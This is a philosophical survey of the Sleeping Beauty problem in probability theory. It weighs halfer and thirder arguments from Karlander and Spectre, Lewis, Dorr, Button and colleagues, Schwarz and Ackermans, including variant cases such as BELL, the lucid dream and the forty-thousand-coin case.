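Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, accepts 2/3 for tails in BELL but denies that the case matches the original. In BELL, Beauty may hear no bell at six o'clock, and she will then be certain of heads. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, she would make this update on about a quarter of the days. In the original she never learns that she is not awake, so she never updates in the other direction. Burock finds the same difference in Weintraub's example, where Beauty may see green instead of red. It holds for COGNIZER as well, since the observer could have heard that the woman was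 still asleep. Karlander and Spectre consider it unreasonable to answer 1/3 for heads in BELL and 1/2 in the original. But that depends on whether evidence can change one's credence when one could never have received its opposite, and BELL does not test this.

Karlander and Spectre offer two other ways to make sense of the prior. One, Horgan's approach, is to treat it as the hypothetical credence Beauty would have if she left out the fact that she is awake. The other, which a referee suggested, is to use her Sunday credence in "today is an experiment waking day", which is close to zero. The Sunday suggestion does not seem to work, because the calculation needs a prior of 3/4. Karlander and Spectre also point out, in a footnote on Weintraub, that "I am awake now" expresses different propositions on Sunday and on Monday. The same is true of "today is a waking day", so Beauty's Sunday credence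 in that sentence is about Sunday and cannot serve as a prior for a claim about Monday.

### Is Monday more likely than Tuesday?

Karlander and Spectre expect the most resistance to the prior of 1/2 for Monday. Many people feel that Monday is more likely, and Karlander and Spectre try to explain this feeling away by reversing the days, so that the researchers wake Beauty on Tuesday in any case and on Monday only if the coin lands tails. Someone who now finds Tuesday more likely has let Beauty's being awake influence what was supposed to be a prior. If they still find Monday more likely, they are probably responding to its coming first, which is no reason to favour it.

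They add that Lewis cannot object to this prior, because he accepts Elga's restricted indifference principle. But accepting that principle does not seem to rule out an objection, because it covers only positions that feel the same from the inside, and a Tuesday in dreamless sleep does not feel like a Monday awake. The principle does apply in BELL, where Beauty is awake on both days.

Karlander and Spectre also argue that a halfer is in trouble whether or not 1/2 is the right prior. If the prior for Monday is p, the calculation gives

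Pr(Tails | Wd) = (1/2) / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 1/(1 + p).

This equals 1/2 only if p is 1. Karlander and Spectre conclude that Lewis's answer requires Beauty to be certain that it is Monday even before she considers that she is awake, and they call that certainty entirely unwarranted. Hawley could accept this consequence, because he denies that Beauty should be uncertain of the day when she wakes on Monday, but Lewis holds that her credence in Tuesday on waking should be 1/4.

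Lewis can avoid the conclusion by questioning a different number, the formula's value of 1/2 for Pr(Wd | d = Tuesday). That value is correct only if the day and the coin are independent before Beauty counts the fact that she is awake, which Karlander and Spectre treat as uncontroversial. But a Lewisian halfer can say that Beauty never gave any credence to "heads and Tuesday", because she could not be awake to consider it. On that view, if it is Tuesday then the coin must have landed tails, so Pr(Wd | d = Tuesday) is 1. Pr(Wd) is then also 1, and the credence in tails stays at 1/2, with a prior of 3/4 for Monday.

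So a Lewisian must give "heads and Tuesday" zero prior credence, but need not be certain that it is Monday. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans shows why the prior must be zero. Suppose Beauty's prior credence in heads is 1/2 and her prior in "heads and Monday" is x. After waking, her credence in heads is x/(x + 1/2), which is below 1/2 if "heads and Tuesday" has any positive prior, however small. Thirders need the further assumption of independence only to get exactly 1/3.

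Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, defends independence with an example. Someone who does not know whether it is Monday watches a stranger toss a coin and hide the result. The stranger promises to raise a hand in one minute if and only if the coin landed tails or it is Monday. Until the minute is up, the rule gives the observer no reason to change their credences about the coin or the day, or to connect the two. Beauty's rule for waking has the same form.

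Pust (2008) argues that Beauty's prior for "heads and Tuesday" must be zero. A credence, he says, has to be one that somebody in a possible situation ought to have, and anybody in any situation ought to be certain of being conscious now. Beauty knows that she is conscious only if the researchers have woken her today, so she could never have left open that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Horgan (2008), in *Synchronic bayesian updating*, replies that a body of evidence supports a claim to some degree whether or not anyone could have exactly that evidence. On his view, Beauty's information minus the fact of her waking supports "heads and Tuesday" to degree 1/4. Karlander and Spectre need this reply if they rely on hypothetical priors.

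Burock raises another problem for priors that include days of sleep. Suppose that on heads Beauty wakes on Monday and then sleeps for seven more days, while on tails nothing changes. There are now eight days on heads and two on tails. If all ten get equal credence, her prior in heads is 4/5, which is wrong for a fair coin. If her prior in heads stays at 1/2, each of the eight heads days gets 1/16, and her credence in heads after waking is (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9. This credence falls towards zero as more days of sleep are added.

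This objection depends on Burock's count of eight days on heads but only two on tails, which means the day and the coin are no longer independent in the prior. If Beauty instead considers the same eight calendar days either way, there are sixteen combinations of day and coin, each with a prior of 1/16. On tails she spends the last six days awake at home, outside the experiment. Three of the sixteen combinations are waking days in the experiment, and one of those is on heads, so the answer is again 1/3, however long she sleeps.

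### Why Beauty cannot do the calculation on Sunday

In an appendix, Karlander and Spectre consider the objection that, if the calculation is sound, Beauty could seemingly do it before the experiment starts. They thank Ofra Magidor for raising a related issue. Suppose the researchers toss the coin on Sunday morning and hide the result. Beauty introduces a name, l, for "the last waking day". She knows that l is a waking day and that it is either Monday or Tuesday, so it seems she should lower her credence in heads to 1/3 at once. But it would be absurd to do so just because somebody has tossed a coin.

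They reply that she can do the calculation with l but that it changes nothing. She defined l as a waking day, so it could not have turned out to be anything else. Pr(Wl) is therefore 1, and

Pr(Tails | Wl) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

The difference between l and d is in what Karlander and Spectre call the reference protocol, the known conditions under which Beauty becomes able to refer to a day. They compare this ability to a measuring instrument. A reading's value as evidence depends on how likely the instrument was to give it in each possible situation. They think the protocol also explains why the Reflection Principle gives her no reason to change her credence on Sunday, when she cannot yet refer to a day in the way that would justify 1/3.

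They illustrate reference protocols with a puzzle that Martin Gardner published in 1959. Mr Smith has two children, and you know that at least one is a boy. There are three equally likely cases (an older boy and a younger girl, an older girl and a younger boy, or two boys), so your credence in two boys is 1/3. You then meet Smith with a child, whom he introduces as his son. If you were equally likely to meet either child, the meeting was certain to be with a boy in the two-boy case and had only an even chance of being with a boy in the other two. Your credence in two boys rises to

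(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

But suppose you know that Smith follows a custom that fathers never appear in public with a daughter. You were then certain to meet a son in all three cases, so your credence stays at 1/3. The two scenarios differ only in the protocol that determines which child you meet.

Karlander and Spectre refer readers to Bar-Hillel and Falk's discussion of such puzzles in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982), which stresses that one has to consider how the information was obtained. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) makes the same point about a stranger version, in which one of the children is a boy named Adam and the usual answer is about 1/2. On Sleeping Beauty itself, *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) criticizes another argument for 1/3 for ignoring the protocol. It says people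 should update on the fact that they learned a particular proposition out of the several they might have learned.

A halfer can use the same idea against Karlander and Spectre. During the experiment, Beauty can call a day "this day" only when she is awake, so d seems as certain to be a waking day as l was. On this view, her protocol resembles Smith's custom, and waking should not change her credence. Karlander and Spectre would point to BELL, where she can name the day before she knows whether the bell will ring. But BELL is a different protocol, as Burock's objection shows.

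It is easy to misjudge a protocol, and Karlander and Spectre seem to do so in a further case. They suppose that after the experiment Beauty will remember exactly one waking, chosen at random if there were two. On Wednesday she names the day she remembers, and they say the same calculation again gives her 1/3. This seems wrong by their own standard. She was certain to remember a waking day however the coin landed, and in a hundred such experiments about fifty of the memories would come from heads. Her credence should be 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails days, which are Lewis's numbers. To get 1/3, the researchers would have to pick Monday or Tuesday at random and let her keep whatever she remembers of that day, which might be nothing.

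Beauty's situation during the experiment matches neither version of the Wednesday case. The thirder's calculation would suggest that someone picks a day at random and checks whether she is awake on it, but no one does this. No one picks out a single waking in each experiment either, since on tails she wakes twice and can say "this day" both times.

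## Later cases and objections: is waking up evidence about the coin?

In BELL, Beauty is awake before she gets the news, so she can have a credence in "heads and Tuesday" (H2). If the bell doesn't ring, she learns that H2 is true. In the original experiment, she sleeps through any Tuesday that follows heads, so she can't consider H2 beforehand or learn afterwards that it is true. Halfers have based an objection on each difference.

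### Can Beauty update on being awake?

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, objected that Beauty never has the prior credence Horgan's argument uses. Horgan replied that his 1/4 measures evidential support, not a credence that anyone could hold. Horgan and Anna Mahtani later proposed a broader rule, which Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, defended against a further reply from Pust. The rule lets a reasoner set aside something she already knows, assign probabilities without it, and then conditionalize on it. It also covers possibilities about the present moment that were not possibilities earlier. This dispute doesn't affect the answer in BELL, where Beauty actually has the credence of 1/4. But if Pust is right, Karlander and Spectre cannot dismiss her being asleep as a mere fact about human bodies, because while asleep she has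 no prior credence to update.

Darren Bradley's objection, a response to a case by Cian Dorr, concerns news that Beauty could never receive. In Dorr's case, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. If it lands tails, they permanently erase her memory of Monday. If it lands heads, they use a weaker drug, and her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. When she first wakes, she gives 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If a minute passes and no memories return, she rules out heads and Tuesday (H2), and her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

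Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty: a note on Dorr's argument for 1/3*, accepts all of this. But he thinks the absence of memories is evidence only because their return would have made her certain of heads. In the original case she can never find out that the coin landed heads, so she cannot treat her failure to find out as evidence. Burock makes the same objection to BELL. In *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), a visitor called Prince Probability lowers his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 when he enters a laboratory and meets Beauty awake. The objection seems to apply here too, because he could presumably have found her asleep.

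In a footnote to his later paper *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr admits that he changed the story "sneakily" by waking Beauty on both days. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the coin makes no difference to the expected amount of conscious, rational life in the universe. If Beauty knew that she was the only rational being and that tails would double her conscious life, he thinks she should answer 1/2. He considers the effect negligible in ordinary cases.

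However, an example from Ackermans suggests that Bradley's principle is too strong. Suppose you know only that it is June, and you give each day equal credence. Someone tosses a coin and hides the result. If it landed heads and today is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. If you are still alive after five seconds, you should be nearly certain of tails, since 30 of the 31 remaining combinations of day and coin have tails. Yet you could never have learned that you had died. What you learn can therefore be evidence even if you could not have learned the opposite, at least if you had a credence beforehand.

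### The lucid dream

In June 2026 Ackermans proposed a case in which Beauty has a credence beforehand but could not learn that H2 is true. She has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. She knows she is dreaming and can reason as well as ever, but cannot tell which day it is. The researchers then wake her or let her sleep on, as in the original case.

| Case | Credence in H2 before the news | Could she learn that H2 is true? | Credence in heads after the news |
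|---|---|---|---|
| BELL | 1/4 | Yes, if the bell is silent | 1/3 |
| Dorr's two drugs | 1/4 | Yes, if her memories return | 1/3 |
| Lucid dream | 1/4 | No | 1/3 |
| Original | Disputed | No | Disputed |

Ackermans argues from premises that a Lewisian halfer already accepts or would find hard to reject:

1. While dreaming, Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads. Her evidence in the dream is her waking evidence without the fact that the researchers have woken her. Lewis thinks that fact irrelevant to the coin, so on his view her credence in heads should be the same.
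2. She gives H2 some credence, because she dreams on both days and cannot tell them apart. A steadfast halfer would deny this, but a Lewisian thinks she is unsure of the day.
3. When the researchers wake her, she conditionalizes on the fact that they have done so. Lewisians already let her conditionalize on centred evidence when she learns that it is Monday.

These steps are enough to lower her credence in heads below 1/2. To reach 1/3, Ackermans adds that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely during the dream and that the day is independent of the coin. Lewis could hardly object, since he accepted Elga's restricted indifference principle. The principle applies to H2 here because the dreams on the two days feel the same. Beauty therefore divides the half for heads equally between the days, and does the same with the half for tails. Waking rules out H2 and leaves three situations that each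 had credence 1/4, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3.

The calculation is the same as in BELL. Karlander and Spectre said that if Beauty could think clearly while asleep, waking would affect her as the bell does. Ackermans describes such a case but does not cite them.

Ackermans says this refutes Lewis's position in its original form. A halfer could still say that waking is relevant only for a Beauty who dreams. Ackermans answers that Elga and Lewis never ruled out dreams, although Horgan did specify dreamless sleep. More importantly, remembering a dream gives Beauty no evidence about the coin. Once she is awake, she has the same relevant evidence whether or not she dreamed, so if evidence alone determines her credence, it should be the same in both cases. A Beauty who did not dream can also work out what she would have believed if she had.

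This gives thirders a better link to the original problem than BELL did, because the two Beauties differ only in a past experience that has no bearing on the coin. But it depends on the premise that evidence alone determines what credence Beauty should have.

### Adding chances and coins

Other cases change what Beauty learns when she wakes. In 2006 Roger White imagined a version in which the researchers, each time they would have woken her, instead activate a device that wakes her with chance c. If c is below 1, everyone agrees that she learns something by waking, since the device might have failed every time. A halfer who updates on Beauty's waking at least once has credence 1/(3 − c) in heads. This is 1/2 when waking is certain and approaches 1/3 as c approaches zero. A thirder says 1/3 for every value of c, which White thought could not be right.

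Horgan replies that Beauty learns the more specific fact that she has been woken today. H1, T1 and T2 each have a probability of c/4 of being true together with that fact, so they stay equally likely whatever the value of c. He adds that White's challenge is a real difficulty for Elga and other thirders who say that Beauty learns nothing new in the original problem. Karlander and Spectre avoid it for the same reason Horgan does.

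Dorr turned White's reasoning against halfers. In his version, Beauty sees the weather through a skylight when she wakes, and each day's weather is equally likely to be any of n kinds. If she updates on the fact that she wakes at least once in the weather she sees, her credence in heads becomes n/(3n − 1). That is 2/5 for two kinds of weather and about 0.34 for ten. Real mornings differ in many details, so a halfer who reasons this way should answer about 1/3 in any realistic experiment. If Beauty keeps her eyes closed at first, she will say 1/2 while knowing that whatever she sees will lower her credence. A Lewisian can avoid this result by updating instead on "it is sunny now", which is equally probable in H1, T1 and T2.

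Button and colleagues wanted an argument against every kind of halfer. Their Toggled case is the two-coin case from the 2010 paper, although they cite that paper only for the idea of keeping Beauty awake on both days. They start with the original case and move the single waking on heads from Monday to Tuesday, which should make no difference to a halfer. In Toggled, a second coin decides which of these two versions the researchers run, so a halfer who says 1/2 in both versions should also say 1/2 in Toggled.

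Karlander and Spectre argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 if she learns on waking that it is Monday. By symmetry, it should also be 1/3 if she learns that it is Tuesday. Button and colleagues then apply the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle, which says that if you would have credence r in A on learning C, and also on learning that C is false, you should already have credence r in A. So Beauty's credence should be 1/3 before anyone tells her the day.

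This argument works against double halfers who follow Meacham's rule, since they say 1/2 before they learn the day and 1/3 after. It does not show that a Lewisian violates the principle, because a Lewisian can still say 1/2 in Toggled after learning the day.

A halfer might borrow a reply from Zhang's *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which discusses a related case of Titelbaum's. A friend shows Beauty red paper on one day and blue on the other, and a die decides the order. Seeing either colour lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. Zhang argues that this does not mean her credence should already be 1/3 before she sees the paper, because on tails she sees both colours, so the two events overlap. "I see red at some point" and "I see blue at some point" do overlap. But "this paper is red" and "this paper is blue" cannot both be true, and neither can "today is Monday" and "today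 is Tuesday". So the reply works only if Beauty has to ignore evidence about her present waking.

Zhang also points out that, by Bayes' theorem, a fall from 1/2 to 1/3 requires Pr(Wake | Heads) / Pr(Wake) to be 2/3. Karlander and Spectre use "Wake" for the claim that *this day* is a waking day. If the coin landed heads, only one of the two days is a waking day, so their numbers give (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. The requirement would look absurd if "Wake" meant that Beauty wakes at some point, since she is certain to do so.

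### Forty thousand coins

Button and colleagues' other argument starts from a case they call Informed. It is like Toggled, except that if the first coin lands heads, the researchers also wake Beauty on the day she would have slept through and immediately tell her that it landed heads. On every other waking, they tell her nothing. Button and colleagues say that if she is told nothing, her credence in heads should be the same as in Toggled.

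They expect a version of Bradley's objection, that silence is informative in Informed because the researchers might have spoken, whereas Beauty was bound to wake in Toggled. They answer that this depends on when we say the experiment starts and ends. Suppose that in both cases Beauty also knows the first coin's result on Sunday and Wednesday, but forgets it in between. This should not affect her reasoning on Monday or Tuesday. If the researchers tell her the result on Tuesday, we could just as well say that the experiment ended a day early, and if they tell her on Monday, that it started a day late. On this description, the researchers tell her nothing during the experiment in Informed either.

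They then extend the case to 40,000 numbered coins. The researchers toss each coin twice and wake Beauty on both days, erasing her memory in between. If a coin's first toss lands heads, a screen shows its number on Tuesday if the second toss lands heads and on Monday if it lands tails. If the first toss lands tails, the screen never shows its number. On either day Beauty should expect to see about 10,000 numbers. Of the roughly 30,000 coins not shown, about 10,000 landed heads on the first toss. The researchers picked one number at random on Sunday. When Beauty sees that it is not on the screen, her credence that this coin's first toss landed heads should be about 1/3.

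This argument counts coins at a single moment, unlike Elga's quick argument from repeated experiments, so a halfer cannot object that it counts tails twice. The other 39,999 coins are independent of the chosen one, so Button and colleagues conclude that the answer should also be 1/3 with only one coin.

A halfer can reply that the changed cases differ from the original and that information that seemed irrelevant matters. Followers of Meacham's rule have to say this, since the rule gives 1/2 in Informed but about 1/3 with 40,000 coins. Button and colleagues respond by working out what the rule implies with two coins. If the screen shows neither number, the rule gives a credence of 3/7 that coin 1 landed heads on its first toss. If the screen shows only the number 2, the rule gives 1/3. So learning about coin 2 changes Beauty's credence about coin 1 by different amounts depending on what she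 learns, even though the coins are independent. Button and colleagues call this absurd.

But a halfer can also accept 1/3 both in Informed and in the case with 40,000 coins, and deny that Informed is equivalent to Toggled. The argument about the experiment's boundaries still leaves a difference between the two: in Informed, Beauty wakes on both days however the coins land, while in Toggled she wakes twice only if the first coin lands tails.

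### Accuracy against evidence

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) grants the thirders' claim that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. He also rejects Pust's objection, since Beauty could be dreaming on Tuesday. But he thinks her credence in heads should be 1/2, because rational credence depends on earlier beliefs as well as present evidence.

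Schwarz asks which way of updating Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to give her the most accurate credences. Accuracy here is a score for how close her credences come to the truth. For someone who keeps her memory and is not tracking the time, the best policy is ordinary conditionalization. But Beauty will have whatever waking credences she chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Schwarz averages the two tails scores, so the expected accuracy is

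1/2 × V(H1) + 1/2 × [V(T1) + V(T2)] / 2,

where V is the accuracy of her waking credences in each situation. The weights on the three situations are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the best credences match them. These are Lewis's numbers, and the same method gives 2/3 for heads once she learns that it is Monday. Adding the tails scores instead of averaging them would give equal weights and a credence of 1/3. In Informed and in Dorr's case, Beauty has two updated belief states however the coin lands, so Schwarz's method gives 1/3 there.

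He defends averaging with the case of Fred. A machine will copy Fred to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. If Fred added the scores, he would plan to wake with credence 2/3 in tails, although he expects no relevant news. Adding would also make someone who is unsure whether the universe keeps splitting people into copies ever more confident that it does.

This supports averaging for Fred, but Schwarz notes that Fred's case differs from Beauty's because there is no Fred on the second moon if the coin lands heads. Fred's evidence therefore arguably supports 1/2 anyway, so the example does not show that someone should keep a credence of 1/2 when her evidence supports 1/3.

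Ackermans objects that Schwarz's rule depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. The rule averages over every occasion on which her Sunday plan for her next update takes effect. In Lewis's version, the researchers erase her memory of Monday's waking even if the coin lands heads. She then wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, so the plan takes effect again, and the weight on Monday's credence falls by half.

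| Version | When the researchers erase her memory | Weights on H1, T1, T2 | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | After Monday, only on tails | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | After Monday, on heads or tails | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/7 |

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday should not affect her credence about the coin on Monday. Ackermans makes the problem worse by increasing the number of wakings on tails to a million. The researchers erase her memory each time, but from the third day on they tell her the date as soon as she wakes. Her evidence on Monday is essentially the same as in the original case, yet the rule gives her a credence in heads of about 0.999998.

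In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses a further difficulty about Beauty's credence in heads on Wednesday, after the experiment. If Beauty were like Fred, that credence should apparently be 2/3, but most people would say 1/2. Schwarz thinks the comparison with Fred fails here because resetting Beauty's beliefs on Monday night does not turn her into a different person. He favours 1/2 but is not sure how to derive it on every theory of rational choice.

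Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over occasions that feel the same to Beauty, on which she must have the same credences. Wednesday no longer affects the result, and all three versions give 1/2. If she has lucid dreams, the repaired rule gives each of the four combinations 1/4 during the dream, and conditionalizing on waking then gives 1/3 for heads. The manuscript prints 1/2 here, which looks like a slip. So a halfer who adopts the rule has a reason to answer differently depending on whether Beauty dreams. Ackermans considers this the most plausible defence of Lewis's answer.

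The repaired rule still counts only the accuracy of Beauty's next credences. On Sunday she also knows that the researchers will later tell her when it is Monday, and that her credence then will depend on her waking credence. If she gives both stages equal weight and measures error by the Brier score, her best waking credence in heads is about 0.42. Schwarz could reject this calculation, since he does not average over a person's whole future. He notes that if we did, someone who would die soon after waking if the coin landed heads, but live a long life if it landed tails, should absurdly wake up confident of heads. But he admits that he has no general rule for which later credences count, and without one it is hard to justify counting only the first.
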